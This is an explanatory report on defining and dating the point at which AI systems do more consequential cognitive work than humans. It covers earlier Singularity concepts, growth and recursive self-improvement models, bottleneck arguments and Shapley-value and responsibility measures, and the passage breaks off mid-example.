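# The Singularity as the point where AI does most of the consequential cognitive work, and how its crossing could be recognised

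## Two meanings of "the Singularity"

"The Singularity" refers to a turning point in human history that some writers expect technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to bring about. The word has had several definitions since the 1950s. In mid-2026 the writer and podcaster KMO gave it two meanings in *I’ve Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony*. The first is the gradual process by which a society becomes an AI-directed civilisation, one in which AI systems in effect make the main choices, whoever formally approves them. The second is the point at which AI systems begin to do more "consequential cognitive work" than humans. KMO thought that the process had begun and that the point still lay ahead.

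KMO explains consequential cognitive work under a slightly different name, "causally relevant cognition", by which he means "the thinking that determines what gets researched, engineered, financed, manufactured, deployed and governed". He does not say that the two phrases are synonyms, but his argument works only if they are, since he predicts that the bulk of causally relevant cognition will pass to machines and then dates that change by the quantity of consequential cognitive work. His definition excludes much of what brains do, including hard thinking such as solving a crossword, but it covers a committee's choice of which drug trials to fund, even though the committee may think rather little about it.

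If A is the amount of such work that AI systems do in a year and H is the amount that humans do, the AI share is A / (A + H), and the crossing is the date when that share passes one half. KMO calls the crossing an "inflection point", which strictly means a point where a curve changes the direction of its bend, but he is describing one quantity overtaking another. He gives no unit for A and H. Without one, the crossing has no date, and choosing one is most of the difficulty.

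The process and the crossing are also less closely connected than KMO suggests. The process is a change in whose thinking decides what a society does, and towards the end of his essay he writes of a transfer of "effective cognitive authority", whereas the crossing depends on the volume of cognitive work that AI does. AI systems could write nine-tenths of a ministry's analyses while its ministers still overruled them every week.

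### Why KMO dropped the word and took it up again

KMO writes as a commentator, not an AI researcher. He has hosted the C-Realm Podcast since 2006 and describes himself there as "a recovering libertarian and Singularitarian". On the Australian radio programme *Greening the Apocalypse* (Triple R, 2017), he recounted how a well-paid early Amazon employee with techno-utopian hopes came to find doomsday scenarios more attractive.

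The doomsday scenario was peak oil, in which world oil production was at or near its maximum and industrial society would fail as the supply shrank. In early 2007 KMO interviewed Dmitry Orlov, a proponent of fast collapse, and the claim that conventional oil output had peaked in 2005 persuaded him. The Singularity then looked impossible to him because collapse would come first. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had forecast human-level AI for the late 2020s, and if fuel shortages had already begun in 2007, industrial research would not last another two decades. The financial crash of 2008 seemed to KMO to confirm that collapse was under way. He also had a social reason to reject the Singularity. The word had become associated with immortality and mind uploading, and he did not want to lose his standing among people who despised such hopes.

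By his account, the narrow claim held up, since conventional output never exceeded its 2005–2006 peak, but the collapse did not follow because fracking and horizontal drilling produced a glut. He notes that Brent crude cost $91 a barrel in 2026 with the Strait of Hormuz under blockade, compared with $75 in July 2006, or about $123 in 2026 dollars. He had already turned away from the collapse story in 2019, when he argued on the C-Realm Podcast that AI and surveillance capitalism would matter more than fuel in the near term. This removes an objection to the Singularity but is not evidence that one is under way. For that evidence, KMO relies on what he sees in AI itself.

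He mostly describes a trend. As of mid-2026, he writes, humans are still in the loop, but that will not last. He holds that every major American AI company now openly aims to use AI to speed up AI development, so the shift starts in that field. He is "nearly certain" that machines will come to do most of the thinking that matters, barring a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war in the next dozen or so years. Humans may then keep only nominal control, a power to approve or refuse that no longer changes outcomes. He adds that people will probably recognise the crossing only in retrospect. He offers no measurement for any of these claims. He has dropped much of the older idea of the Singularity, and does not expect to upload his mind or to have nanobots rebuild his body.

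### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The earliest of the older senses comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be carrying humanity towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. It is unclear whether the word was von Neumann's or Ulam's, since Ulam summarises the conversation without quoting anyone. His sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines. Nor does he mention black holes, although KMO writes that the term originally referred to the breakdown of known physics inside one. The black-hole comparison appears in a 1983 magazine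 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This conclusion also requires that, from one generation to the next, the difficulty of designing a better machine increases no more than the machines' ability does. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

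Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, connected von Neumann's word with Good's machine by using "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He explicitly called superhumanity its essence. He also expected prediction to fail, because nobody can work out in advance what a mind far better than their own will do. Science-fiction writers, whose trade is extrapolation, had begun to feel this as "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge did not think the Singularity had to come from AI, and he listed four possible routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, very close interfaces between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

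Kurzweil's view is the closest to KMO's, because he had already compared all machine intelligence with all human intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) placed the Singularity at the point where technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow, and dated it to 2045. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the arithmetic behind the date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and that the world will spend at least 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is enough for 10⁹ thousand-dollar purchases, so each year adds 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, the low end of his range. He estimated the same total for all living human brains, using roughly 10¹⁶ for each brain and rounding the population to 10¹⁰. By the mid-2040s, in his projection, a thousand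 dollars buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the machines made in a single year add 10³⁵, a billion times the total for all human brains.

Kurzweil had his own crossing, in the early 2030s, but he reserved the word "Singularity" for the billionfold mark. AI Impacts objected that he gives no reason why a billionfold lead should transform human life when parity does not, and that he compares one year's production of hardware with all existing human brains. His measure also falls short for KMO's purpose because calculations per second measure only capacity, and a data centre has the same capacity whether it designs vaccines, writes spam or stands idle.

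Kurzweil also used the word in two senses. Besides giving the Singularity a date, he described it as "a future period" of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, which makes it a process, much like KMO's.

### A majority of the work

The crossing is a more modest idea than these, since it concerns only how the work is divided between humans and AI. No machine has to be cleverer than every human, because enough mediocre ones would suffice. Growth does not have to run away either. AI's share could rise by two percentage points a year, pass one half and settle at 55 per cent. The future can also remain as predictable as before. Someone with good data might forecast the crossing years ahead, and the week after it might look much like the week before. KMO expects far more, including systems that think faster than people and help design their successors. Those are forecasts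 about what will cause or follow the crossing, and the definition does not depend on them.

The AI share can also rise because humans do less. If people gave up thinking about research and government while the machines did not improve at all, H would fall and the crossing would still happen. KMO imagines someone complaining that machines will do all the thinking because people will have turned off their brains. He answers that AI would outpace humanity even if everyone went back to long division and memorised epic poetry. That may be right, but it is a prediction about A and does not rule out a crossing caused by a fall in H.

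KMO's crossing could happen without Vinge's Singularity, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 million people do consequential thinking alongside 300 million copies of an AI system, and that each copy does half as much of it as one person. The copies contribute as much as 150 million people would, so the AI share is 150 / 250, or 60 per cent, and the crossing has happened. Vinge's Singularity has not, because no copy matches a good specialist at anything and the copies are not fast. Vinge counted a human-like mind running at very high speed as a weak form of superhumanity. He described a world like this one, in which progress without superhumanity yields "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

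A defender of Vinge could reply that 300 million cooperating copies amount to a superhuman mind, since he allowed that a network might become one. This reply holds only if the network can do something that a large, well-run organisation cannot, because universities have outthought their individual members for centuries and Vinge did not treat their founding as the Singularity.

The reverse could happen through Vinge's biological route. Suppose a gene therapy gives a few thousand people intellects far beyond any that existed before. They remake physics within a decade, and nobody else can follow their work or predict what they will do next. This fully meets Vinge's definition of the Singularity, but the new minds are human, so all their work counts towards H, and the AI share might be a tenth or zero.

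The result is less clear for enhancement through interfaces, because it is hard to say whether a thought that passes between a brain and a chip belongs to A or to H. In his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the date of 2045 and expects that by then people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. Nobody could calculate the AI share for such a population, because human and machine work could not be separated. KMO's definition suits a world where the two are still mostly separate, which is roughly the case in 2026.

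### Tokens, inference, agents and self-improvement

Quantifying A requires knowing what the machines' work consists of. Most of these systems are language models, programs that developers train on very large bodies of text. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and nearly everything a model does for its users happens during inference.

A language model reads and writes in tokens. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The ratio differs in other languages. Some models also generate tokens of internal reasoning that do not appear in the answer, so a model can generate many more tokens than a short reply contains.

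In the simplest use, a person asks a question and the model runs once, whereas an agent is a model that runs in a loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as models with tools, such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and with code, called scaffolding, that connects the parts. A user states a goal in ordinary language; the agent plans a step, takes it, examines the result and plans again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes in its definition the ability to delegate tasks to other agents and to work with little or no human oversight. Every pass through the loop uses tokens, as *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and some passes correct the agent's own mistakes, so an agent that gets a task wrong may well produce more text than one that gets it right.

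Recursive self-improvement is a loop on a larger scale, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. It turns Good's argument into an engineering aim. KMO describes it as a matter of degree, in which the current generation of AI is assigned as much as possible of the work of creating the next. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, more strictly ties "full" recursive self-improvement to systems that can build their own successors entirely. Some recursive self-improvement was already happening in 2026 by KMO's description, but the stricter definition had not been met, and eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reported the company's caution that the industry might never meet it. The crossing does not require full recursive self-improvement, because the AI share could pass one half before any AI system had built another if banks, laboratories and ministries went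 on handing work to models that human engineers had designed.

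## When a gradual change looks like a single event

Even without a unit for A and H, some facts about the crossing follow from how fast the two quantities grow. Suppose that AI work grows by a factor a every year and human work by a factor h, and that both factors stay constant. Write s for the AI share, A / (A + H). The ratio of AI work to human work, A / H, equals s / (1 − s), and it grows by a factor a / h every year. If t* is the date of the crossing, then at any time t, in years,

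s = 1 / (1 + (h/a)^(t − t*)).

This is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. The share stays close to zero for a long time, climbs steeply and then flattens out just below 100 per cent. It rises at a rate of ln(a/h) × s × (1 − s) per year, which is highest when s is one half. The curve therefore bends upwards before the crossing and downwards after it, so KMO's term "inflection point" is correct for the share, though not for A. AI work grows exponentially, so its curve always bends upwards, and it multiplies by the same factor in the year of the crossing as in the years on either side.

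The inflection falls exactly at one half only while a/h is constant. It comes later if the growth rate of AI work is rising, because the share is still accelerating when it passes one half, and earlier if that rate is falling.

### Twenty-five-fold against 4 per cent

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate both growth rates for research, one of the kinds of thinking on KMO's list, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They put the growth of AI research effort at about 25-fold a year and the growth of human research effort at about 4 per cent. AI research effort here means the research contribution of all running AI systems, expressed as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much.

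The 25 is the product of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency and a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing hardware available for inference. MacAskill and Moorhouse derive the efficiency gain from falling prices. When the language model GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, a million tokens cost $20. By early 2025, a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 for the same amount, a 500th of the price. They think 25 is probably too low because it assumes that developers use every improvement to run more copies, when they could also build cleverer models. The figure also leaves out improvements to a model after its main training, which would raise it to 75 if Anthropic's informal estimate of another threefold a year is right.

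The figure may also be too high. Token prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, and cheaper chips also help the stock of hardware grow, so multiplying the two numbers counts some of the gain twice. Prices also fall when suppliers accept smaller profits. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson allow for such effects and settle on a doubling of efficiency every six months, or fourfold a year. At that rate, AI research effort would grow tenfold a year.

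The growth rate of AI work makes surprisingly little difference to the shape of the curve. For AI's share to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the ratio of AI to human work, A / H, has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. If AI work grows 25-fold a year and human work grows 4 per cent, the ratio multiplies by about 24 each year, and the rise takes ln 81 / ln 24, or about 1.4 years. It takes just under two years at tenfold growth and about three at 4.6-fold, a rate that comes from counting machine output.

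| Time | AI share at 25-fold growth | AI share at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years before the crossing | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 year before | 4% | 18% |
| 6 months before | 17% | 32% |
| The crossing | 50% | 50% |
| 6 months after | 83% | 68% |
| 1 year after | 96% | 82% |
| 2 years after | 99.8% | 95% |

AI's share of cognitive work could rise from 17 per cent one January to 83 per cent the next because the amount AI does keeps growing at its usual rate and passes the amount humans do, which hardly grows. Someone who measured the share only once a year would naturally conclude that a particular event had caused the rise.

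The share will rise from 1 to 99 per cent only if growth lasts long enough for A / H to increase about 10,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow far more than that, by a factor of 10¹¹ over a decade, even if AI does not speed up its own development. If they are badly wrong and growth stops early, the share will level off, possibly below one half.

### What a bad measurement does to the date

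If A and H are known for some date, the crossing lies ln(H/A) / ln(a/h) years after it. Now suppose that a survey overstates the ratio A / H by a factor E. The estimated crossing then comes too early by

shift = ln E / ln(a/h) years.

A tenfold error moves the date of the crossing by about 0.7 years if growth is 25-fold a year, and by about 1.5 years if it is 4.6-fold. A hundredfold error moves it twice as far. At the faster rate, two researchers could disagree a hundredfold over how much a page of machine analysis is worth and still date the crossing within about 17 months of each other. This is encouraging, because nobody knows how to measure that value well.

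The tolerance comes entirely from the speed of growth. If AI work grew by only 20 per cent a year against 4 per cent for humans, a tenfold error would move the date by 16 years. The formula also assumes that the error stays the same size. If machine output grows 25-fold a year but more and more of it is worthless, so that the useful part grows only 4.6-fold, the error is in the growth rate, and its effect depends on how far off the crossing is. From a share of 1 per cent, the crossing would be about three years away instead of a year and a half. An error in the growth rate can be worse than a large error in the level, and it is harder to notice because a single survey cannot reveal it. The formula also gives only the date of the crossing, not how long people would take to be sure of it.

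### What changes at parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "parity" for the point where AI research effort matches human research effort. This is the Singularity's crossing, but only for research. They think parity is likely within two decades and possible within a few years. In places they describe it more strongly, as the point where AI systems can collectively do almost all the research thinking that humans can. A huge volume of routine AI work would meet the first description but not the second.

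They argue that total research effort grows at roughly the human rate of 4 per cent a year while humans do nearly all research. Once AI effort reaches parity with human effort and keeps growing at anything like its present rate, the total grows much faster. Even a hundredth of AI's present growth rate, 24 per cent a year, would be six times the human rate. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing, AI does not accelerate its own improvement, and the other trends slow by about 30 per cent. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for the decade after parity, or about 10⁷-fold in all. They calculate that a 600-fold rise in total effort over ten years would compress a century of technological progress into that decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Growth in the conservative scenario is still about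 a thousand times that.

However, the argument also holds when AI's share is well below one half. Total effort grows over the following year by the factor s × a + (1 − s) × h, the average of the AI and human growth factors weighted by their shares at the start of the year. If AI effort grows 25-fold, an AI share of only 1 per cent makes total effort grow by 28 per cent, seven times the human rate. At 10 per cent, total effort grows 3.4-fold. It grows 12.8-fold at 49 per cent and 13.3-fold at 51 per cent, with no jump in between. At these rates, AI becomes the main source of growth in research effort two years before the crossing, when its share exceeds about 0.17 per cent and it starts to add more new effort in a year than humans do.

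A threshold of one half can still be useful as a convention. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if every advance looks modest, people may never agree that anything serious is under way. They suggest setting a "trigger point" beforehand, such as when AI has automated 50 per cent of the labour of machine-learning researchers. Such a marker is useful even if little changes when it is crossed, just as a legal age of majority is useful even though people change little on that birthday.

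### A threshold somewhere else

Recursive self-improvement could add a real threshold to this gradual change, because better software lets the same computers do more AI work. Eth and Davidson ask whether this loop would speed up or die away if AI systems did all AI research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

They explain the problem with a toy model in which progress consists of papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling gets. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second takes only three papers, and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months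 and keep getting shorter, so that infinitely many fit into eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the one before.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use r, the number of times software capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Data on image-recognition software suggest an r of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4, and data on computer chess suggest 0.8. After adding gains that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more hardware for their experiments, which may explain some of their success. Since this range includes 1, the historical data do not show whether the loop would accelerate.

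Eth and Davidson consider only complete automation, but the simple model extends their condition to earlier stages. If AI does a share s of AI research and humans do the rest, a 1 per cent rise in AI work raises total effort by only s per cent. The loop is then s times as strong, so progress speeds up by itself only when s × r is greater than 1, which means AI's share must exceed 1/r. This threshold is 71 per cent for an r of 1.4, and no share is enough if r is below 1. The threshold would be one half only if r were 2, the top of the lower range. It also applies only to AI's share of AI research, which is a small part of all consequential cognitive work.

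Later estimates have not settled whether the loop is strong enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes returns to efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing does on tasks AI can already perform, from returns to capability, which is the fraction of research tasks AI can perform at all. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with wide margins of error, and the explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is more negative, at least for the recent past. It calculates that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers'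 own accounts of their speed-up, which are generous, imply about 9 per cent, though Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. The two results are compatible, because Tadepalli projects where the trends lead in the long run, while Cunningham and colleagues look at roughly the last two years.

Even an intelligence explosion may have no single decisive moment. In mathematical models, a singularity is a finite date at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that when progress comes in separate rounds, each with a finite gain, this can happen only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If designing, training and testing a new system always takes at least a week, capabilities may grow faster than any exponential but will remain finite at every date. The toy model reaches a singularity at eight months only because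 its later doublings take minutes, then seconds. Ord considers it highly unlikely that real development times can shrink so far.

### When more thinking adds little

Adding A and H, as this report has done so far, assumes that machine thinking can always replace human thinking. In Tadepalli's model, human and AI research capacity can be added only if the fraction of research tasks that AI can do is at least X / (L + X), where L is the number of human researchers and X is AI research capacity, measured in researchers. This fraction is the same as the AI share, so at the crossing, where the share is one half, AI must be able to do at least half of the tasks. If it can do fewer, its capacity is concentrated on those tasks and the humans become the bottleneck on the others.

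The loss can be very large. If AI can do 30 per cent of research tasks, even unlimited AI capacity would raise research output to only about 2.5 times what humans could achieve alone, using Tadepalli's value for how well one task can substitute for another. AI's share of total capacity would still be close to 100 per cent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes this reasoning further and argues that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the last 1 per cent, human checking, would hold back the rest.

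Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They divide it into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers everything that people can do remotely, and assume that each needs the other. For example, a better recipe still needs a cook. A simple formula with this property is Y = 2 / (1/P + 1/I), where Y is economic output, P is physical input and I is intelligence input. If P and I are both 1, Y is 1. With P fixed, increasing I to 10 raises Y to about 1.8, increasing it to 100 raises Y to 1.98, and no increase raises Y to 2. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. It could make the crossing hard to notice in any measure except AI's share of consequential cognitive work, though it would not delay the crossing.

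Their conclusion depends on the two sectors being complements. If they are substitutes, and people can replace physical goods and services with virtual ones, output in the same model keeps growing as AI does. Kording and Marinescu set the strength of the link between the sectors using a figure for labour and capital in manufacturing, which may not carry over. They also point out that people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that cheap computers brought only moderate economic growth. Both are reasonable grounds to expect diminishing returns, but neither involves an increase close to those that MacAskill and Moorhouse project.

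MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to such arguments that overall technological progress is an average over fields and does not have to wait for the slowest. They add that abundant thinking would make far better use of existing equipment, since it would be worth putting enormous effort into choosing and designing each experiment, and that AI-designed robots could eventually increase the physical input too. The point about robots is the most damaging to the saturation argument, which holds only while P stays roughly fixed, but it is also the slowest to take effect because someone has to build the robots. For the first few years after a crossing in research, the bottlenecks may well matter more than the growth rates.

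### Many crossings

The answer about averages assumes that fields move at different speeds, and there are good reasons to expect this. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, and less in drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI is more likely to accelerate first in tasks whose answers are easy to check. Under the date-shift formula, if AI work grows equally fast in two fields but starts a hundred times smaller relative to human work in one of them, that field crosses about a year and a half later if growth is 25-fold a year, and about three years later if it is 4.6-fold.

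The date of the overall crossing depends on how one combines the fields. Suppose humans do equal amounts of work in two fields, AI work grows 25-fold a year in both, and the second field crosses three years after the first. If one adds up all the work, the total AI share passes one half less than three months after the first crossing, because AI work in the first field soon exceeds the human work in both. Humans still do almost all the work in the second field at that point. If one instead averages the two shares, the overall crossing comes a year and a half after the first. By then AI does 99 per cent of the work in one field and 1 per cent in the other, and the average is rising by less than three percentage points a year, its slowest rate between the two crossings.

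## What makes cognitive work consequential

Adding fields up and averaging them both require measuring AI's share in each field first, and how to do that depends on what "consequential" means. KMO dates the crossing by a "quantity", which sounds like a volume, but he also uses "determines" and "cognitive impact", which are about effects. An economist might prefer the market value of the work, if only because statistical offices already collect figures on it.

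### Three readings and three dates

The volume reading counts all thinking that feeds into research, engineering, finance, manufacturing or government, in proportion to its amount. A 40-page analysis counts in full even if the ministry that reads it then sets it aside. The value reading counts what the thinking adds to economic output, which in practice means what buyers pay for it, less the cost of purchased inputs. The difference reading compares what happened with what would have happened without the thinking. A one-line warning that stops engineers from building a bridge on bad ground has almost no volume and may earn no fee, but it makes a large difference.

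The volume and value readings can give dates that are years apart, even if every measurement is perfect. MacAskill and Moorhouse have AI thinking growing 25-fold a year, but a factor of ten comes from falling prices, so if their figures are right, spending on it grows only 2.5-fold. Suppose that AI now does 1 per cent as much thinking as humans, that a unit of either costs the same, and that human thinking grows by 4 per cent a year at constant pay. AI thinking then overtakes human thinking in volume after 1.4 years, but in spending only after 5.3 years. By then AI would be doing more than 100,000 times as much thinking as people, at a price per unit close to zero.

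The value reading also works poorly for government, because governments do not sell their decisions. National accounts value most public services at what they cost to provide, so a finance minister's thinking is valued at roughly the minister's salary, whatever the size of the budget.

On the difference reading, neither growth rate gives the date of the crossing, because that date depends on what AI systems and people could each achieve without the other, and they do much of their work together.

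### Dividing a joint result

Suppose a human researcher alone would produce results worth 20, an AI system alone would produce 30, and the two together produce 100. The obvious way to measure the difference each one makes is to remove it and see how much the result falls. Without the human, the result falls from 100 to 30, a loss of 70. Without the AI, it falls to 20, a loss of 80. The two losses add up to 150, which is more than the 100 they produced together.

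The removal test can also give too little credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Without either one, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so the test credits neither of them. Rescaling the losses to add up to the total cannot fix this, because both losses are zero.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that always divides exactly the whole. Imagine the parties joining the project one at a time, with every order equally likely, and credit each with whatever it adds at the moment it joins. Its share is the average over all the orders. If the human joins first, the human adds 20 and the AI then adds 80. If the AI joins first, it adds 30 and the human adds 70. The human's average is 45 and the AI's is 55. For any number of parties n, the share of party i is

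φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every group S that includes i, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v(S) is what the group can achieve by itself. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of joining orders in which i arrives just after the rest of S.

Shapley started from four conditions, not from the joining orders, and proved that only one rule satisfies them (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*). The shares must add up to the total. Two parties that contribute the same to every group must get the same share. A party that contributes nothing to any group gets nothing. When two projects are combined, each party's share must be the sum of its shares in the two. Serrano regards this last condition as the one with the least ethical content, a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. Relaxing the conditions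 produces families of related rules, according to *The Shapley Value* (1988). For instance, each party could keep what it would have achieved alone, 20 for the human and 30 for the AI, and the remaining 50 could be split in the same proportion. The AI would then get 60 instead of 55 and the human 40, so the figure of 55 is a reasonable convention rather than a fact about the AI.

The choice of convention affects the size of the shares more than the date of the crossing. In the Shapley division, AI leads by 10, the same as its lead when each party works alone (30 against 20). With two parties these leads are always equal, because the joint result adds the same amount to both shares. AI's share therefore passes one half when AI alone could achieve more than humans alone. The removal test gives the same date, because its results, 80 for AI and 70 for humans, also differ by that lead of 10. The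 proportional split gives the same date too.

This condition is hard to meet. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure for training leading models. If AI development needs those contributions, AI systems alone would have achieved almost nothing in it, whereas people had done AI research for decades before the systems could help. On the difference reading, humans were therefore still ahead in this field, however much of the code and text machines produced.

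If neither the human nor the AI can achieve anything alone, the Shapley rule gives each of them half the credit, even if the AI wrote 99 per cent of the text. Giving the AI 99 per cent of the credit would make no more sense than attributing 99 per cent of a field's area to its length because the field is 99 metres long and one metre wide. As long as humans and AI remain indispensable to each other, AI's share stays at exactly half, so the crossing does not happen, however fast AI work grows.

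The crossing could also come suddenly. Suppose that AI can achieve nothing alone, people alone can achieve 20, and together they achieve 100. AI's share is 40 per cent. If a new generation of systems learns to choose problems and check its own results, so that AI alone could achieve 95, its share jumps to 87.5 per cent although the joint result is still 100. In practice, AI systems would probably acquire these skills earlier in some fields than in others, which would make the rise more gradual. But the logistic curve and the tolerance for bad measurements apply to the volume reading and need not hold for the difference reading.

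The word "alone" is also somewhat vague. If every AI system stopped working tonight, offices that had reorganised around them would be in chaos for months, but the loss would shrink within a few years as people hired and retrained. If human thinking were removed instead, it is unclear how much should go, because the people who keep the power stations running think as they do so. An estimate of the difference either side makes has to state how long the other side has to adapt and which human work continues.

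### Who counts as one party

The example treats all humans as one party and all AI systems as another. KMO's definition suggests this grouping, but others give different answers. Sempere imagines an Indian state with 10 million inhabitants, whose government vaccinates 30 per cent of them, and a charity whose reminders raise the figure to 35 per cent. If the government is one party, the charity's Shapley share is 250,000 vaccinations, half of the extra 500,000. If the government consists of ten agencies and all ten are needed for vaccination, the charity's share for the same work is one eleventh of the extra, or about 45,000.

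The same arithmetic applies to AI. In a project that needs an AI system and ten government departments, the AI gets 50 per cent of the value if the departments count as one party and 9 per cent if they count separately. Counting AI as several parties raises its combined share if all of them are necessary, but lowers it if they are interchangeable. In Sempere's figures, an employer with one vacancy gets 75 per cent of the value when there are three equally good applicants and 50 per cent when there is only one. Similarly, a laboratory that needs just one of three equally good AI models gets 75 per cent, and the models share the other 25 per cent. The arrival of a competing model can therefore reduce AI's measured share without reducing what any AI system does.

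In Serrano's parliaments, a party's influence can differ greatly from its size. In one of them, two parties each hold 46 of the 100 seats, a third holds five, and three more hold one each. A bill needs 51 votes. Any two of the three largest parties can pass it, but none can alone, so the rule gives each of the three one third of the power, including the party with five seats. The one-seat parties get none, because their votes never change the result. In another parliament, one party has 90 seats and all the power.

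For the crossing, it is probably still best to treat AI and humanity as two blocs, because KMO asks about each as a whole. But neither acts as a bloc. No one can decide whether "the humans" will take part in a project, and a ministry choosing between suppliers can never remove all AI.

### Responsibility for a yes or a no

Some of the most consequential decisions, such as whether a regulator approves a drug, have no quantity to divide. For such outcomes, *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. If a candidate wins six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so N is zero and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins eleven to none, five others would have to switch before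 any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

In the earlier example, the measure depends on how good the joint result has to be. If the regulator approves a drug only when the evidence is worth at least 90, the human and the AI are both necessary, and each has a degree of 1. At a standard of 15, either alone would have been enough, so each has a degree of 1/2. At a standard of 25, only the AI would have been enough alone, so it has a degree of 1 and the human has a degree of zero, although the human contributed as much as in the other two cases.

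Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees need not add up to 1. In the vote of six to five, they add up to six. They therefore cannot give an AI share, but they do measure how many backups there are, which the share does not show. If any of several AI models could have done the job, each has a low degree of responsibility even when AI as a whole was indispensable. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" may have been a better name. They also recognise that a person who decides a vote of one to nil seems more responsible than one of the hundred who win by 100 to 99, although both have a degree of 1. They mention work on a definition based on the Shapley value that would distinguish the two cases.

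Another of their cases resembles the AI that writes 99 per cent of the text. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Their definition seems to give each of them 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch, but the two are equal either way. Because many people feel that the first person is more responsible, Chockler and Halpern propose weighting each party's contribution by its size. For cognitive work, this would make volume a measure of importance again, which the difference reading was meant to avoid.

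The unweighted measure matches human judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within the group better than the simple removal test did. It may therefore be a good guide to whom people will praise or blame for joint work by humans and AI, but this is different from how much each contributed.

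### Large in total, small at the margin

A party's total contribution can be large even when the last unit of its work adds almost nothing. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates this with a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. The crop depends on how many peasants work the field. In a hypothetical AI version, a laboratory replaces the landlord and copies of an AI system replace the peasants. The laboratory produces nothing without AI, 60 units of output with one copy, 90 with two and 100 with three.

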